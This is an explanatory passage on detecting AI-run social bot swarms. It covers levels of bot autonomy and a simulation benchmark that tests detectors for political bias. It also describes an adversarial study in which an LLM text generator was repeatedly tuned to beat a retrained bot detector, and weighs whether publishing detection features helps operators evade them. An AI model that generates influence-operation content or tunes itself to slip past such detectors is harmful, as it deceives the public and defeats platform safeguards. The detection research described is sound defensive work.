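As of October 2026, they had found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They think the components are available and the cost of combining them is falling.

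A New York Times investigation, summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots on social media. The two accounts can both be right. Bots that write and publish without anyone approving each post are autonomous in an everyday sense, but they belong on the second level if people still set the strategy and the bots don't share what they learn. If the bots also adjusted to responses as a group, they would be on the third. Either would be serious, though short of the self-directing swarm on the fourth.

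Adaptive agents would weaken several signals at once. They could hold conversations, vary their wording and keep different hours, so similarity networks built on identical links or matching timing would have less to work with. Because the agents would still share a goal, a defender could look for accounts that push the same claims in different words or change subject together. But members of a political movement also do this, so telling them apart from coordinated accounts would be even harder than it is now.

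*TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of crisis discussions on Telegram, tests whether detectors have learned politics instead of coordination. It adds artificial campaign channels to as many as 195 genuine ones, so the true label of every channel is known, which is not the case in real data. The test sets each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the campaign channels, then measures the share of genuine channels on each political side that the detector wrongly flags. A much higher share on one side indicates that the detector has learned politics. *TeleTwin* also counts how often the simulated genuine channels repeat a campaign's story in their own words. This matters for misinformation classifiers because the story then comes from accounts that aren't part of the campaign. Because the campaigns are simulated, the results can't show how real operators behave.

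### Retraining as a contest

A detector learns from past bots, so it starts to lose accuracy as soon as operators change tactics. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in a laboratory in *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*. In each round, they adapted a text generator to the current detector, then retrained the detector on the generator's latest output. Each retrained detector therefore faced a generator that was one round ahead of its training examples.

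| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's F1 against the current generator | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Retraining helped, since later detectors generally did better than earlier ones against the same generator, but the score levelled off well below where it began. Kong and colleagues' detector also used account details and follow links, neither of which changed. Katyal's combined model lost little performance when only the text changed because it had put little weight on text. Kong and colleagues' detector evidently depended on text much more, so including durable signals doesn't protect a detector if training favours the fragile ones.

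The generator in this experiment had direct access to the detector's scores. An operator on a real platform usually learns only which accounts have not been removed, and learns this more slowly. Detection performance on real platforms may therefore drop less between updates than it did in the experiment.

How much a detector loses depends on how often its developers update it and how old their examples are. Suppose it catches 90% of bots when its training examples are completely current and loses 5 percentage points a week after that. If T is the number of weeks between updates and L is the age in weeks of the newest examples at each update, its average catch rate is

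90 − 5 · (L + (T − 1) / 2)

| Weeks between updates (T) | Age of newest examples (L) | Average share of bots caught |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 82.5% |
| 12 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 62.5% |

In this example, taking four weeks to find and label new bots does as much damage as updating every twelve weeks instead of every four. Real losses would come in jumps, whenever an operator found something that worked, but the example still suggests that finding new bots quickly matters as much as frequent retraining. Echeverría and colleagues' classifier sometimes needed only 16 examples of a new botnet. However, the signals most likely to reveal those first examples, such as shared devices, are private.

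If the new labels for frequent retraining come from accounts that the old detector flagged, the next version will also repeat the old one's mistakes. Developers can reduce this risk by labelling a random sample of accounts by hand, including ones that no detector has flagged.

### Publishing the features

Operators can learn what to avoid from the papers and code that describe a detector. Katyal acknowledges that a list of useful features can also help operators evade detection, but defends publishing it, arguing that earlier papers had already named the features and that the trade in old accounts is well known. Trokhymovych and colleagues released their detector and the program that generated their training data, but withheld the data to protect users' privacy. Anyone can now run a post through the detector before publishing it. The researchers ask that nobody use it to train language models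 to escape detection, but they cannot enforce this.

Openness can help bot operators evade a detector, but it also lets outsiders find the detector's mistakes. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, and Gallwitz and Kreil, could show that Botometer flagged politicians, doctors and journalists only because anyone could submit accounts to it. A secret detector can make the same kinds of mistakes without the public learning of them. X took an unusual middle course in July 2026, posting live updates for 24 hours about its campaign against chatbot spam (Montti, 2026, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*). The updates showed users that the platform was acting, but they didn't let anyone measure how many genuine accounts it removed by mistake.

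Publishing a detection signal does more harm when the signal is easy to fake. Operators can respond the same day if a platform reveals that it penalises posts with many hashtags, but if it reveals that it compares devices, they still have to buy devices and keep them separate. A platform could therefore publish the kinds of data it uses and its error rates for different groups of users, while keeping exact thresholds and easily evaded text rules private.
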